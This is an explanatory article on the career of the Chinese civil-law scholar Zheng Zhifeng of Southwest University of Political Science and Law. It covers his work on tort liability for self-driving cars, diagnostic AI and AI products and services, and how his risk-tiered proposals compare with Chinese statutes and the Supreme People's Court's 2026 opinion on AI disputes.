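# Zheng Zhifeng: career and work of a Chinese scholar of civil and technology law

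## Who is Zheng Zhifeng, and what training and posts are on record?

Zheng Zhifeng (郑志峰) is a Chinese legal scholar and a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law (SWUPL, 西南政法大学) in Chongqing. Zheng works in civil law, mainly on tort law, the rules on who must compensate whom for harm outside a contract. Zheng also studies how these rules should apply to personal data and artificial intelligence, including who should pay when an AI product or service injures someone and what the injured person should have to prove. In March 2024, Zheng was one of seven Chinese experts who wrote and published an unofficial draft of a national AI law (the "scholars' draft").

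### Posts

Documents confirm Zheng's posts only for a few months of 2024. The drafters' text appeared on the WeChat account of an institute at East China University of Political Science and Law on 16 March. In May, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, produced an English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), whose opening page gives every drafter's rank and employer. It lists Zheng as a professor at SWUPL. Three of the seven drafters, including Zheng, were full professors, three were associate professors, and one was a senior engineer at a telecommunications research academy. Zheng had therefore reached the top academic rank by the spring of 2024 at the latest.

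In the same month, the social-science journal of Beihang University in Beijing published a set of short essays on whether China needs an AI law, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法* ("AI Law"), including one by Zheng. The byline at the head of the collection gives only Zheng's university, but the signature under Zheng's essay also gives the title of professor and the unit, the Institute of Science and Technology Law (科技法学研究院).

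Two longer articles came out in the fourth issues of two law journals that year, and a journal database gives a different affiliation for each. It lists the Institute of Science and Technology Law again for Zheng (2024), *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article in Wuhan University's law review on who should be responsible for AI in use. It lists SWUPL's School of Civil and Commercial Law (民商法学院) for Zheng (2024), *人工智能产品责任的立法更新*, an article on product liability in the journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. Professors at Chinese universities often belong to a teaching school and a research institute at the same time, which would explain the difference. A move from one to the other when one article was already at the printer would explain it equally well.

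The product liability article also lists a grant from the National Social Science Fund, a major state funder of research in the humanities and social sciences, as youth project 20CFX041. The first two digits of the fund's project numbers usually give the award year, here 2020. The database entry gives neither the project's title nor its leader, so the grant is evidence that the fund supported the work but only weak evidence of Zheng's standing at the time.

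Reliable sources have not yet been found for Zheng's degrees and where Zheng earned them, the subject of any doctorate, Zheng's first appointment, promotion dates, supervision of doctoral students, offices in learned societies, or roles in 2026.

Searching by name alone would be a risky way to fill those gaps, because other people share the name. For example, a footnote in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, an article on criminal responsibility for self-driving car crashes, cites a 2018 article by a Zheng Zhifeng on tort liability for such crashes, published in the law journal *法学*. The name and subject both fit, but the footnote gives no employer, so the match is only probable until the 2018 article's author note confirms an affiliation with SWUPL. If the match is correct, Zheng was writing about liability for self-driving car crashes at least six years before the scholars' draft.

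### The university and the institute

SWUPL is one of five Chinese universities that grew up around the teaching of law and that Chinese lawyers call "academies". At least one member of each helped write the scholars' draft. The Chongqing news site 华龙网 counted 6,932 SWUPL graduates in 2026, with 4,296 bachelor's degrees, 2,477 master's degrees and 159 doctorates (华龙网's *西南政法大学举行2026年毕业典礼 6932名2026届毕业生扬帆启程* (2026)).

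Much of SWUPL's teaching concerns foreign and international law. 光明日报's (Guangming Daily, a national newspaper) *西南政法大学：实践导向培养涉外法治人才* (2026) described a class that pairs South-East Asian languages with the law of the countries that speak them, and students who argue World Trade Organization disputes in a moot court. SWUPL also has a School of Artificial Intelligence Law. 长安街知事's *龚宝冬一个县城网格员，也是西南政法大学培养的精英吗？* (2026) reported that SWUPL's president, Lin Wei, spoke of one of that school's 2023 graduates at the opening of the 2026 academic year, so the school was teaching undergraduates before the scholars' draft existed. No document places Zheng in the school, and the 2024 affiliations suggest a post elsewhere.

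The name of the Institute of Science and Technology Law indicates its field, and Zheng's essay and article on AI show that one of its professors works in that field. No account of the institute's founding, staff or research programme was found.

### The law that Zheng works with

Tort law deals with compensation and applies independently of criminal law. Two documents issued by China's Supreme People's Court in 2026 show the division. In February the court issued a guiding case on dangerous driving, under which a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver and is responsible for safety under criminal law. On 7 September it issued an opinion on disputes involving AI, which covers compensation. If a defect in the car and a mistake by the driver together cause harm, the injured person may claim from the driver and also from the maker or seller. The business reporter Liu Xi compared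 the two documents (刘 (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*) and noted that a carmaker does not escape product liability merely because a human was supposed to be watching the road.

Whether a claim succeeds depends on which of Chinese law's three standards of liability applies. Examples involving a single car can illustrate all three.

Suppose the car runs into another and does 100,000 yuan of damage. Under fault liability, the ordinary rule, the owner of the damaged car has to show that the other driver did something wrong, such as following too closely or looking at a phone, in order to be paid. In practice, the traffic police assign each driver full, main, equal or secondary responsibility, and the drivers share the loss according to fault, as the lawyer Tian Yongwei explained in a round table for the Legal Daily (法治日报's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026)).

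Under presumed fault, the defendant pays unless it can show that it was not at fault, so it loses if nobody can establish what went wrong. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies this standard to anyone who handles personal data. If a company stores a car's location history and the data leaks, the car's owner has to show the leak and the harm, while the company has to show that its own conduct was sound. The owner could hardly prove how the company behaved without any way to inspect its servers.

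No-fault liability is stricter still, because proof of careful conduct does not help the defendant. If the brakes fail because of a flaw in the car, the maker owes compensation even if its engineers tested them thoroughly. This is the standard for producers in product liability, the branch of tort law that deals with defective goods. The injured person can also sue the maker or the dealer directly, without suing the driver. According to Tian, the maker has to pay if the injured person shows that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the accident.

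China's Product Quality Law treats a product as defective if it poses an unreasonable danger to people or property, or if it falls short of the official safety standards for its type. The maker escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product into circulation, that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation, or that the science of the day could not have detected the defect. The last of these is called the development risk defence. These questions are manageable for a brake pad, but when software changes through updates after the sale, even the date of the defect is hard to establish. Zheng's article on product liability is largely about how to handle such terms when the product is an AI system.

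Some liability rules do not fit a single category. Tian explained that when a car hits a cyclist who has done nothing wrong, the car's side pays. If evidence shows that the cyclist was partly to blame, the payment is reduced in proportion. If the driver was not at fault at all, the car's side still pays up to a tenth of the loss, or at most 10,000 yuan on a loss of 100,000 yuan. The rule resembles presumed fault because the cyclist does not have to prove that the driver was careless, but the payment owed when the driver was not at fault is a limited form of no-fault liability.

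The standards can also apply to the same accident. In Tian's example, a driver takes both hands off the wheel and falls asleep, and the assistance system fails to sound the alarm it should. The driver is at fault and the car is defective. The Supreme People's Court points to Article 1172 of the Civil Code, among other provisions, for such cases. Under that article, people who separately cause the same harm each pay their own share, or equal shares if nobody can tell the shares apart. If a court puts 60 per cent on the driver and 40 per cent on the defect, a victim who has lost 100,000 yuan collects 60,000 from one and 40,000 from the other, and bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. Tian compared this to the court cutting a cake according to each side's fault and its contribution to the accident. The comparison is a little awkward for the maker, whose liability does not depend on fault,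 so its share has to depend mainly on how much the defect contributed.

This is no longer an unusual case. An official of China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that 70.5 per cent of the new cars sold that year had Level 2 assistance, which can steer and brake while the driver keeps watch. Proof is difficult because the manufacturer holds the records of what the system did. The September opinion allows courts to require whoever controls the data to hand over complete event records, as far as the case needs them. Ji Xuehong, who studies the car industry at North China University of Technology, had already argued for going further and placing more of the burden of proof on the party with more information. Ji thought this would also benefit carmakers, since the data can show that a driver failed to take over in time.

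All these rules centre on the Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2021. Its seventh and last book covers tort liability. Article 1165 states the fault rule and provides for presumed fault, and Article 1166 provides for no-fault liability. Later chapters cover harm from particular sources, including defective products, traffic accidents and medical treatment. Special statutes such as the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law add detail.

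All three liability standards apply in medicine. *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* (刘, 2025), Liu Ruishuang's article in a Chinese journal of medical ethics, describes fault as the general rule for medical harm, with presumed fault and no-fault liability as supplements. A patient normally has to prove that the hospital or its staff were at fault. The law presumes fault if the hospital hides or falsifies the records, and the maker of a defective implant is liable without fault. Liu thinks this arrangement still works while AI has too little influence on the treatment to alter the chain of cause and effect. Once a highly autonomous system does alter it, Liu argues, the old rules divide the risk unfairly between doctors and patients.

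A judge who shares that worry has limited power to act on it, because under Articles 1165 and 1166, presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a statute provides for them. The Supreme People's Court could sort car accidents among the existing rules, but only the legislature can put a whole class of AI services under no-fault liability. The stricter standard Zheng wants for high-risk AI systems would therefore require legislation.

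## How did Zheng's work move from tort law to data and AI?

Zheng's confirmed work on technology begins in 2017 with research grants. That year the Ministry of Justice funded a youth project on the challenges that self-driving cars pose for private law, which includes tort law. Chongqing's education commission funded research on legal safeguards for "Internet Plus", the state policy of moving traditional industries online. In 2018 a laboratory of the industry ministry funded research on AI and social legislation. Zheng credited all three grants in a translation, Weaver (2019), *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The Legal Liability of AI Robots"), published in the first 2019 issue of the journal *财经法学*. Zheng signed the translation as a lecturer at SWUPL and director of a research centre there on self-driving law.

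Given this signature, the SWUPL scholar almost certainly also wrote the 2018 article on self-driving car crashes in the journal *法学*, since SWUPL had a Zheng Zhifeng with funding for exactly that subject.

The evidence for a separate period of work on data is much thinner. Four other articles may be Zheng's, but no author's note yet ties them to SWUPL. Two date from about 2015. One concerns torts in which one party causes the harm and another creates the opportunity for it, as when a hotel's poor security lets in an attacker. The other concerns the right to be forgotten, a person's claim to have websites or search engines remove outdated information about them. The remaining two, from about 2018 and 2019, deal with privacy in the age of AI and with privacy by design, which means building data protection into a product before anyone uses it. If all four are Zheng's, the work on data began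 before the work on cars. It would also be plausible, though still only a hypothesis, that Zheng's focus moved from compensating people after harm, to stopping ongoing harm through deletion, to trying to prevent harm through design.

### A traffic law built around the driver

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Huang Bo, a doctoral student of criminal law at Xiamen University, described the crash in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法应对* (2018). The sensors had detected the woman, but the software classed her as something that needed no reaction. The person in the driver's seat was not looking at the road and did not take over.

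Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law would determine who pays for an accident on a Chinese road. Shen Jianbo (沈, 2024) examines the rule and the cases under it in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）*, an article in a Waseda University law journal. Compulsory insurance pays first, up to its limit. Between drivers, the rest is divided by fault. A stricter rule protects pedestrians and cyclists, and the car's side is fully exempt only if the victim caused the collision on purpose.

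The traffic police base their grades of responsibility on camera footage, the car's event recorder and the scene, and record them in a certificate. In Shen's account, a party with full responsibility bears 100 per cent of the loss, one with main responsibility 70 per cent, equal 50 per cent and secondary 30 per cent. Judges usually adopt the grade but may depart from it. In a case from Baise in Guangxi, the police had held a motorcyclist and a student equally responsible after the student crossed the road outside the pedestrian crossing. The court put the main responsibility on the motorcyclist because the party with the more powerful vehicle has to take more care.

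All of this concerns how people behaved, but Chinese law also treats fault as a state of mind. People act intentionally if they foresee the harm and want it or let it happen. They are negligent if they fail to foresee harm they could have foreseen, or foresee it but are too confident that it will not happen. Software has no state of mind for a court to examine. In Arizona, the inattention of the person in the driver's seat could count as negligence, but a driverless taxi would have no such person.

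Liability cannot easily be shifted from the driver to the owner. When someone other than the owner is using a car, Article 1209 of the Civil Code makes the user pay, and the owner contributes only if also at fault. Shen's examples of such fault are lending the car to a drunk or unlicensed person, or failing to notice a defect the owner should have known about. In another Guangxi case, a man who went to work in Guangdong left his car and its keys at home, and his brother drove the car and killed someone. The court made the owner pay 30 per cent of what the insurance did not cover. A taxi company that keeps its driverless cars in good repair has done nothing comparable, and a passenger in the back seat is hardly the car's "user" in the sense of someone who drives it.

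That leaves the manufacturer, and the courts define defects fairly broadly. In two cases that Shen describes, fireworks flew sideways and blinded someone in one eye, a spectator in one case and the buyer in the other. The makers lost even though official inspectors had passed their products, because the courts asked mainly whether the product was unreasonably dangerous. But the victim must still prove the defect and its link to the injury. Shen explains that victims usually sue the driver, alone or together with the manufacturer, because the police certificate provides most of the proof they need against a driver. When there is no driver, they have only the harder claim against the manufacturer.

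### Whom Zheng would hold liable

Zheng took up this problem in *自动驾驶汽车的交通事故侵权责任* ("Tort Liability for Traffic Accidents of Self-Driving Cars"), in the fourth issue of *法学* for 2018. Part of Zheng's answer is cited in a later article on criminal responsibility for such crashes, *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*. A user who switches on automated driving in thick fog or on an icy road, despite being told that it is unsuitable, is liable if the car then fails to recognise a pedestrian or skids.

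This applies the ordinary idea of fault to an earlier decision. The user no longer steers, but can still be careless in choosing when to let the system steer. The article on criminal responsibility treats maintenance similarly, relying on an American law review article. A user who ignores a repair warning is responsible for the worn brakes or the dirty camera. Neither rule would settle who was responsible for the Arizona crash. Huang mentions no ignored warning, and the failure lay partly in how the software interpreted the sensor data.

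Zheng returned to the subject in 2021 with *自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任的立法论与解释论*, published in that year's third issue of *东方法学*. The title distinguishes interpreting existing law from proposing changes to legislation. The Civil Code had come into force that January, so there was a new text to interpret, and the subtitle describes the paper as a study from the perspective of the Code's provisions.

In that article Zheng reads Article 76's rule for pedestrians and cyclists as presumed fault. According to Shen, most scholars and courts, including the tort scholar Cheng Xiao, read it as no-fault liability instead. Supporters of this view note that a faultless driver still owes up to a tenth of the damages, and that the only exception is for deliberate collisions. Under presumed fault, they argue, a driver who proved they had been careful would owe nothing.

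A case from Suqian in Jiangsu fits the majority view well. The police found the rider of an electric tricycle fully responsible for a collision with a car, but the car's side sued for the damage and lost. The court reasoned that a car is faster, heavier and harder than a tricycle, so it has to bear more of the danger. That looks like liability for the risk of driving a car, regardless of who was at fault.

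According to Shen, Zheng's reading also has support from the tort scholar Yang Lixin, some court decisions and Bai Jingfu. Bai's explanation of the bill amending the law appeared in the national legislature's bulletin in 2008. Sun Yurong, another supporter, compares the Chinese rule with intermediate forms of liability in Japan, Korea and France. The cap of a tenth also supports this reading, because a driver who was not at fault avoids at least nine tenths of the damages.

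The disagreement matters most when nobody was careless, which might happen often with automated cars. Suppose a driverless taxi injures a pedestrian who did nothing wrong, and one million yuan of the loss remains after insurance. Under a no-fault reading, the car's side would owe the whole million. Under presumed fault, if it could prove that it had taken proper care, the cap might reduce its payment to 100,000 yuan. The pedestrian would then have to seek the rest from the manufacturer and prove a defect.

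This extends both readings beyond the ordinary cars the legislature wrote the rule for. It also reveals little about what Zheng thinks the law should be. In a 2024 article on AI in use, Zheng supports no-fault liability for high-risk systems.

### The car as defendant

Some lawyers would make the machine itself liable when there is no driver. Zheng knew this argument well from translating it. The 2019 piece is an extract from a book by John Frank Weaver, a lawyer in New Hampshire. Zheng had translated the whole book for the publisher 元照 in 2018, under a title that means "Robots Are People Too".

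Weaver first looks for a responsible human. People who use AI to do skilled work better must supervise it and are liable if they fail to, but people who use it for convenience have no duty to supervise it. Weaver puts self-driving cars in the convenience group because most people will buy one to read or sleep on the way. Holding the person who starts the car liable would then be as absurd as holding someone liable for a lift accident because they pressed the button.

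Cases are difficult when everyone behaved properly. In one of Weaver's examples, a deer runs in front of a self-driving car, which swerves into the next lane. A second self-driving car swerves to avoid the first and hits a tree, breaking a passenger's arm. Both cars took the safest option available, and neither had a defect. Weaver would treat the AI as a legal person when paying compensation, with money from compulsory insurance or an industry fund. The victim would only have to show that the AI had caused the injury, and would accept a smaller payment in return, as in workers' compensation schemes. Weaver thinks that making owners or manufacturers pay would deter them from buying or building such machines.

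Other Chinese scholars were making similar proposals at the time. Xu Zhongyuan's *论智能汽车侵权责任立法* (2019), published in *法学* a year after Zheng's article there, based a liability scheme for smart cars on what Xu called "instrumental personality". *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* (2019), from the law school of Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, set out a more detailed plan. For a privately used car, insurance would pay first. The police would then assess the car's responsibility as the "driver", and the car would pay from its own property, with a right to recover money from designers, makers, sellers or users. For public transport, the industry as a whole would pay through a fund.

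The legal scholar Feng Jue objected to this line of thought in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* (2020). Feng argued that its supporters had compared robots with companies without showing that the comparison holds, and that the burden of proof was on them. Feng's own criticism starts with where the compensation would come from. A car has no money until somebody provides it, and Weaver accepts that owners, makers and developers would bear the cost in some form. An insurance scheme or fund could pay victims without making the car a legal person, so legal personality seems to add little. Zheng's translation does not show that Zheng agreed with Weaver on this point, and the 2024 article assigns liability to providers and users.

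### Shenzhen's rules of 2022

Shenzhen, which has special legislative powers, gave a more conventional answer in its 2022 regulations on connected vehicles. Under Article 53, when the car's side is responsible for an accident, the driver pays, or the owner and manager pay if the car has no driver. The manager is someone with lawful control of the car, such as a person who leases it. If a defect caused the accident, whoever paid can recover the money from the maker or seller.

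Under these rules the person in the seat would have paid for the Arizona crash, and Uber would have paid if the car had been empty. The victim does not have to find the fault in the software before being paid. The first rule is hard on drivers, though, because one who has followed the instructions may have to pay first and then sue a carmaker. Shen links this rule to Level 3 automation, at which the system does all the driving in certain conditions and the human only has to respond when alerted. Shen complains that the city did not properly explain why the driver should be liable at Level 3, or the owner and manager at Level 4, where the system is designed to work without human help.

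*地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究* (2025), a comparison of local rules, favours a different division of liability. Ordinary traffic liability would apply to the person if the automated system was off, and an expanded form of product liability would apply to the car if it was on. This puts the cost closer to the company that wrote the software, but victims again face the problem of proving a defect. Shenzhen's rules came a year after Zheng's second article on cars, and no known document links the two.

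### The same question in a hospital

Zheng's next confirmed article is *诊疗人工智能的医疗损害责任* ("Liability for Medical Harm Caused by Diagnostic and Treatment AI"), published in the first issue of *中国法学* for 2023. *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定* (2026), an article on diagnostic AI, includes it in its reference list, which confirms where it was published and its subject, but not its conclusions.

The problem resembles the one with cars. Suppose a doctor relies on software that missed a tumour on a scan. The doctor is like the person in the driver's seat, the hospital like the car's owner, and the developer like the carmaker. Under the usual fault rule the patient may lose, because a doctor who checked the scan as carefully as colleagues would have may not be at fault, even though the diagnosis was wrong.

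Under Article 1223 of the Civil Code, a patient harmed by a defective medical device may claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital, and a hospital that pays can recover the money from a manufacturer that is responsible. Shenzhen had to create this kind of route for driverless cars. When diagnostic software misses a tumour, Article 1223 helps the patient only if the software counts as a device and the miss counts as a defect. Even good diagnostic software misses some tumours, so one miss is weak evidence of a defect.

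The doctor's role also varies more than the driver's. The extract from Weaver's book that Zheng translated compares several surgical robots. Robodoc, which had performed more than 24,000 operations by 2010, cuts the cavity in the thigh bone for an artificial hip. Once it starts, the surgeon only has to hold an emergency switch. With Acrobot, the surgeon moves the cutting tool by a handle and the machine keeps it inside a safe area. A surgeon who uses Acrobot still does the cutting and can do it carelessly, while one who uses Robodoc can be careless mainly in starting the machine or failing to stop it, much like Zheng's driver in the fog.

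Weaver argues that surgeons have to supervise in either case, because surgical AI exists to improve skilled work. Liu Ruishuang has since proposed that the law should set compliance duties for operators of medical AI and a standard for a "reasonable AI". A court could then ask whether the system, as well as the doctor, performed well enough. When considering causation in a 2024 article on product liability, Zheng distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one.

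### A change of subject within tort law

Zheng has not explained the change of field in any confirmed text. The closest to an explanation is the title of the 2017 grant, which presents self-driving cars as a problem for private law. Any further explanation is inferred from titles and dates.

Zheng had the grant on self-driving cars the year before the Arizona crash, so the crash cannot have started Zheng's interest in the subject. Zheng appears to have stayed within tort law while moving from cars to medical software. The articles of 2018, 2021 and 2023 all have the Chinese word for liability (责任) in their titles, and each concerns an injury for which liability under existing rules falls first on a human driver or doctor. Zheng may have worked on data protection earlier, but it is not confirmed who wrote the articles on privacy and the right to be forgotten. For now, the grant on "Internet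 Plus" is the only firm evidence of an interest in the internet.

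## What does Zheng propose on liability for harm caused by AI?

In 2024 Zheng turned from particular machines to AI in general in two articles, both listing Zheng as the only author. In one, Zheng proposes adapting product liability to AI. In the other, Zheng proposes "application liability" (人工智能应用责任), a new kind of liability for those who put AI to use, whether the AI is a product or a service. Both are proposals for legislation, and Zheng may have revised them in later writing.

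### AI as a defective product

In the article on product liability, Zheng first proposes that China begin drafting its AI law and revising the Product Quality Law at the same time, so that the rules on product safety match the rules on who pays when a product is unsafe. Otherwise, a flaw could breach the safety rules without counting as a defect in a claim for compensation.

The Product Quality Law covers things processed or made for sale, which suggests physical goods. Zheng argues that a product need not be tangible. Under a strict physical test, a hospital that bought diagnostic software inside a scanner would have bought a product, but a hospital that downloaded the same software might not have. Zheng also thinks the information an AI system produces can sometimes be a product. The line between AI products and AI services would have to be drawn type by type.

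Chinese courts seem to be taking a narrower view. In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, analysed the Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion on AI disputes. Sun places AI in a physical device, such as a self-driving car, under product liability because it acts directly on people and property. Sun writes that generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly injure anyone. That is usually true, but a chatbot could tell a patient to take ten times the safe dose. If the chatbot's answer is a product, as Zheng's argument allows, the patient could claim for a defect without showing that the company was careless.

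Then the court has to decide whether the product was defective. Zheng wants official technical standards to reflect the new safety needs of AI. Zheng also says that judges deciding whether a product was unreasonably dangerous should consider how the maker described it, how other products affected it, what it learned by itself and how updates changed it. For example, a household robot might be safe on delivery but learn to move too fast around children. Sun similarly says that courts should now weigh the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user had.

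On causation, Zheng distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one. If software correctly flags a shadow on a scan and the doctor dismisses it, the doctor's decision looks like the cause of the missed tumour. If the software sends patients home without a doctor checking the scan, no human decision comes between its error and the harm. Zheng would have courts ask whether the user's conduct or the AI's autonomous conduct was a superseding cause, a later event so important that courts disregard earlier ones. Zheng would also add a presumption of causation, requiring the defendant to disprove the link between defect and injury. How much this helps claimants depends on what they must show before the presumption applies.

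Zheng would narrow two of the maker's existing defences. The first covers defects that arose after the product entered circulation. Read literally, it could excuse a carmaker whose update made a sound car's brakes defective, so Zheng wants courts to take updates and learning into account. Zheng would also restrict the development risk defence according to the risk of the system and require makers to keep monitoring their products after sale. A maker that ignored later accident reports could then hardly rely on what scientists knew when the product was sold.

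### Liability for AI in use

Product liability does not cover every AI service, and it always requires a defect. Zheng's article on application liability aims to cover harm from both products and services once they are in use. It divides the parties into developers who build AI, providers who offer it to others, and users.

Zheng argues that developers should not be the first to pay, based on three principles: relief for the victim, "one-stop" handling of the claim, and risk. Suppose a delivery robot in a hotel knocks a guest over. One company trained the robot's model, another built its navigation software, and a third supplies and maintains it. The guest knows only the hotel. Under a one-stop rule, the guest could settle the whole claim with a single nearby defendant, and the businesses would work out among themselves who bears the cost.

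In Zheng's view, whether that defendant should be the provider or the user depends on whether the AI is a product or a service. This distinction affects how much the user controls. A hotel that owns a robot decides where it runs and when it is maintained, while a firm that uses an online translation service controls little except the text it types in.

Cheng Ying, an engineer at a government-backed telecommunications academy, raised a difficulty for this approach in the same 2024 collection as Zheng's short essay. Cheng wrote that Chinese rules already tend to put liability on service providers, although providers have little control over the technology. Zheng could reply that paying first is different from bearing the final cost. But that reply works only if the provider can recover the money, and a small company that has signed a large developer's standard contract may have no way to do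 so.

Zheng considers a single standard of liability too inflexible and proposes no-fault liability for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI. No-fault liability for high-risk AI would compensate victims fully, spread the risks of the technology fairly and avoid a conflict within the liability system, presumably with product liability, which is already no-fault. Without a matching rule for services, a person injured by a dangerous AI service would have a weaker claim than one injured by an equally dangerous AI product.

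### One injury under three standards

Suppose the hotel guest breaks a wrist and loses 80,000 yuan. A camera recorded the collision, but nobody can explain why the robot failed to stop. Assume too that the law makes the hotel, as the user, the liable party.

If the robot is high-risk, the guest has to prove that they suffered a loss, that the robot caused it, and that the hotel was using the robot. The hotel then pays 80,000 yuan, no matter how well it looked after the robot.

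If the robot is limited-risk, the guest must prove the same things, but the hotel can avoid liability by proving that it took proper care. It might show that it had the sensors serviced on time, installed the updates and kept the robot out of crowded corridors. If it has lost the records that would prove this, it may have to pay the full amount even though it was careful.

If the robot is low-risk, the guest must also prove that the hotel was careless, for instance that staff ignored a warning about a dirty sensor. Since nobody knows what went wrong, the guest will probably get nothing from the hotel. The guest could still bring a claim against the manufacturer, but would have to prove that the robot was defective. Zheng's presumption of causation would help link the defect to the broken wrist, but would not necessarily help prove the defect.

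The camera makes causation easy to establish here. Causation would be much harder to establish for someone rejected by a recruitment program, because even no-fault liability would not settle whether that person would otherwise have got the job.

### Who assigns the tier?

In the hotel case, 80,000 yuan can depend on the label, so it matters who applies it. Zhang Linghan, who worked with Zheng on the scholars' draft, wrote in the 2024 collection that the government's AI authority should grade systems by their importance to the economy and society and by the harm they could do, and should change the grades as the technology develops.

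That may suit a regulator, but it fits compensation less well, because a system can be important without being likely to injure anyone. Changes in grade also create awkward cases. If the authority moves the robot from low to high risk in June, a guest injured in March will want the new standard applied, and the hotel will want the old one. Presumed fault and no-fault liability also need a basis in statute, so the legislature would have to state clearly that an agency's grading can alter what a claimant must prove.

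Xu Rongling, of an internet law institute in Hangzhou, rejects risk-tiered liability in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* (2025). Xu traces it to the European Union's AI regulation and argues that it confuses administrative law with tort law, leaving everyone unsure of their liability. Xu would keep the liability standard tied to the kind of right that the victim lost, and use the public interest to decide where regulation takes over. Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University also separates regulation from tort law in *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024). Ding favours regulating risk by industry and context, with tort law dealing with businesses after harm occurs.

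Xu has a point about the grades, because a credit-scoring system might be rated high-risk for its potential to discriminate against thousands of people, and that rating is a poor guide to how a court should handle a claim for a broken wrist. But danger already affects the standard of liability in Chinese tort law. The Civil Code imposes no-fault liability on operators of nuclear facilities and civil aircraft, for example, and Zheng argues that sorting AI by risk follows the same general principles. The difference is that the Code names those activities. A statutory list of AI systems, written specifically for deciding compensation and separate from the regulator's grades, would answer much of Xu's objection, though the legislature would have trouble keeping it current.

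Zheng's short essay allows for something like this. In it, Zheng expects the AI law to be fairly general and later statutes on particular applications to add their own rules on rights, duties and liability.

### Would no-fault liability deter useful systems?

Shen Weixing, who heads an institute of AI and law at Tsinghua University, said this worry was the main point of contention while the court was drafting its opinion. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a television interview, Shen defended the fault standard by saying that companies that have done nothing wrong do not have to pay.

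In *AI产品侵权归责原则的法经济学考察*, 蒋 and 高 (2024) also argue for fault-based liability, at least for producers, on economic grounds. Under their scheme, a producer at fault shares the loss with the driver, but if the producer took due care, the driver bears all of it. This protects the producer but leaves the loss with a driver who can do very little about the software. People might then be reluctant to buy such cars, which would also hold the technology back.

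No-fault liability can drive a useful AI system out of use when its operator earns less from it than the harm it causes. In a hypothetical case, a diagnostic system is worth 10 million yuan a year to patients and causes 2 million yuan of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. An operator that earns 3 million yuan from the system after other costs could pay for the harm and carry on, but one that earns only 1.5 million would withdraw it, even though it does far more good than harm. Under fault liability, the system would stay in use and the injured patients would bear the 2 million yuan loss themselves.

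So the danger is greatest where the operator receives only a small part of the benefit and cannot raise its prices. This may often be true of medical AI in public hospitals, which is also likely to fall in the top tier. Insurance would help an operator survive a bad year, but the premiums would still have to cover the expected harm. In its favor, no-fault liability would remove a system that did 1 million yuan of good and 2 million of harm, while fault liability might let it continue. Zheng's tiers at least keep the danger away from low-risk systems.

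### Open source

An open-source developer publishes code, or a whole model, for others to use and change. The law could exempt such a developer from regulatory duties, such as filing risk assessments, but a victim could still sue. A separate exemption from liability would block the victim's claim, whatever the regulator required.

Han Xuzhi, of East China University of Political Science and Law, would leave the provision of free open-source AI outside the scope of the AI law. Han would also exempt open models from liability, because their publishers can hardly control what others do with them. Cheng Ying also proposed exempting open-source models from legal liability. Zheng, by contrast, sees no need for a separate open-source defence in product liability. This position is compatible with supporting lighter regulatory duties for open-source developers.

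Zheng's view is easier to defend if we read the two 2024 articles together. A claimant would have to find the defect in the open model itself, not in what another company built on it, and developers would not be the first to face liability under application liability anyway. A blanket defence would also protect a large company that gave away a faulty model to attract customers to its paid services. The case for an exemption is stronger for volunteers, who earn nothing from their code and could be ruined by the cost of a lawsuit even if they won.

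The court's 2026 opinion takes up part of this case, according to 安 (2026) in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*. Judges are to consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, and may then excuse open-source developers to an appropriate extent. If a developer gives away some of the code modules needed for AI software and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, a court may find it not liable when someone else's use of the code infringes another's rights. The court's reason, given in its commentary, is that such developers make no money from the licence and usually have little control over later use.

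This falls well short of the exemption Cheng proposed. The word "may" leaves the decision to the judge, and it is doubtful whether a complete model counts as some code modules. The rule is also among the provisions on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether it applies to claims for physical injury. Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in Guangming Daily that the limits of the exemptions for open and closed models are among the points that still need more workable rules.

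### What Chinese courts apply in 2026

China still had no dedicated AI law when the Supreme People's Court issued its opinion, and Zheng's three tiers are not part of the rules. Article 3 of the opinion makes fault the standard unless a statute provides otherwise. A judge should take risk into account when deciding whether somebody was at fault, by considering how autonomous and transparent the system was, how much harm it could do, what precautions were technically possible, and what the user could foresee and control. The hotel would therefore have to be more careful with a more dangerous robot, but the guest would still have to prove that the hotel had been careless.

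The rules on evidence make this a little easier. 程 (2026), in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, pointed out that if a party refuses without good reason to produce records it holds, the court may accept the other side's claim that the records would hurt that party. A hotel that hid the robot's logs could therefore end up almost as badly off as under presumed fault. But if it handed over complete logs and they didn't explain what happened, the guest would be in the same position as at the end of the low-risk example.

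Under a notice rule for generative AI services, a provider becomes liable for output that damages someone's reputation or privacy if the victim notifies it and it fails to take timely steps, such as stopping the output. A user who deliberately provokes the harmful output is also liable. Cheng had recommended a notice-and-removal rule in 2024. The court considered industry's interests, but the People's Court Daily reported that the court's adjudication committee also wanted to restrain developers' and providers' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

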